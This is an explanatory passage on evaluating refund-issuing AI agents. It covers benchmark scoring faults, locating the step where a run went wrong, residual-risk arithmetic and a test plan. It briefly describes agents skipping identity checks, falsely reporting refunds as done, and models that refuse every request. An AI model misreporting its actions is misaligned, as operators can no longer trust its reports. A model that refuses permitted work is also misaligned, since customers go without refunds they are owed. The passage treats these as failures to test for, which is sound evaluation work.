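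A count of violations can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A program called AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. One very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which doesn't necessarily affect the customer. Skipping the identity check before a refund is far more serious. A shop should count minor and serious violations separately and test the serious rules directly.

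The record test can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault that arose when a separate scoring program used τ-bench. τ-bench works out the expected result by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The scoring program read the database after this step, so it often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Across 4,320 runs, replaying the agents' actual calls on a clean database cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's score fell by between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first. τ-bench's own score avoids this fault because it records the agent's result before the reset.

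### Finding the step where an error began

When a test fails, a developer needs to know which step to fix. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find that step. The dataset has 693 agent runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, and human annotators found hallucinations in 443 of them. The models had to identify the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. If an agent copies the wrong item code in step 2 and refunds that item in step 5, the model should identify step 2.

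With the full run in a single prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 13 models and found the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use were much harder to locate:

| Model | All hallucinations | Tool-use hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
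| Random guess | 8.7% | 7.2% |

The five commercial models averaged 11.6% for tool use, and the best of them scored 19.4%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse than guessing. The paper's summary gives the 11.6% in a way that suggests it is the best model's score.

GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing the model each run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's best, but used more than three times as many tokens.

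The test is harder than everyday debugging because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models agreed about whether and where an error occurred. The models also date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases. *AgentRx* (2026), which also studies how to diagnose failed runs, attributes the difficulty to long runs, random variation, multiple agents and noisy tool outputs.

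A model can suggest where a run went wrong, but its suggestion needs checking. If the harness has recorded the source of each argument, code can find the first call with an unsupported value. To confirm the cause, a developer can correct the suspected step, run the rest again several times and see whether the result improves.

### Estimating the residual risk

The shop can now estimate how many wrong refunds will get past its checks. If n is the number of refunds the model proposes each day, e the share that are wrong and s the share of wrong refunds that the checks stop, then:

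wrong refunds per day = n × e × (1 − s)

Suppose the model proposes 1,000 refunds a day, 2% are wrong and the checks stop three quarters of those. The shop still pays out five wrong refunds a day:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 5

If the errors are independent, it will have only two or three days a year without one.

Residual risk is the expected harm from the errors that get through, so it depends on which errors those are as well as how many. Suppose that 12 of the 20 daily errors are overpayments costing 180 dollars each. The other eight name the wrong item and cost 10 dollars each in staff time to correct. Each set of checks below stops 15 errors and misses five.

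| Errors stopped | Errors left | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 overpayments and 3 wrong items | 5 wrong items | $50 |
| 7 overpayments and all 8 wrong items | 5 overpayments | $900 |

A developer should therefore estimate e and s separately for each kind of error. They can estimate s by replaying known wrong calls through the checks. Combining the stop rates of several checks is riskier, because two checks can miss the same errors. For example, an agent and its reviewer can miss the same error when both lack the same record.

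Testing can put an upper limit on the error rate, but a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a shop issues 1,000 refunds a day, an error rate of 1% means about ten wrong refunds a day. When a large number of tests produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To show that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes wrong, the shop would therefore need about 3,000 tests without an error.

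Those tests must also be independent and resemble real requests. Running 15 requests 20 times each gives 300 runs, but they may amount to only 15 tests if each request either always passes or always fails. In that case, about 18% of request types could still fail even if every run passed.

The shop should keep measuring errors after launch. In the example above, about 985 refunds go through each day and five of them are wrong. Someone who checks a random 50 a day against the customers' messages should find a wrong refund about every four days.

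### A test plan

The shop can start with 30 real requests, remove the personal details and write down the records that each should leave. It then runs several versions of every request. For a broken lamp, they could look like this:

| Version | What changes | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | One refund for the lamp and an accurate reply |
| Renamed tool | `refund_item` becomes `credit_order_line`, with the same description | The same result as the ordinary version |
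| Missing tool | The harness removes every refund tool | No change to the records, and a reply that says the refund has not happened |
| Missing value | The customer writes "it arrived broken" and names the lamp only if asked | A question, then one refund for the lamp |
| Unreported fault | The order lookup leaves out the lamp but returns "ok" | No refund for another item, and no claim that the lamp was refunded |
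| Reported fault | The payment service pays but returns a timeout | One refund in total, and a reply that matches the records |

The ordinary version is necessary because a model that refused every request would pass some of the other versions. The renamed version tests for the hallucination escape that Qi and colleagues found. Developers can also adapt tasks with missing functions or parameters from the Berkeley leaderboard.

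Before testing the agent, the shop should test the checker with two simple scripts. The first makes no calls, and the checker must fail it on every task that requires a refund. The second makes the correct calls and must pass the record test. The first script would have exposed the fault Chen describes, because the scoring program would have credited it with refunds it never made.

The agent then attempts each of the six versions of the 30 requests 20 times, for a total of 3,600 runs. At the average cost per run on ThinkingBox-Bench, the runs would cost about 310 dollars with GPT-5.4 or 1,140 dollars with Claude Opus 5, not counting the simulated user. For each version, the shop should report how many requests always passed, sometimes passed and never passed. It should also sort the failures by type, since models with similar scores on ToolFailBench needed different remedies.

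Even if all 30 requests succeed, up to about 10% of request types could still fail. After the first round, testing new requests will therefore reveal more than repeating the old ones. The best source of new requests is live traffic, where each wrong refund that someone finds can become a test. The shop should rerun the whole set whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a tool's definition or the serving software.
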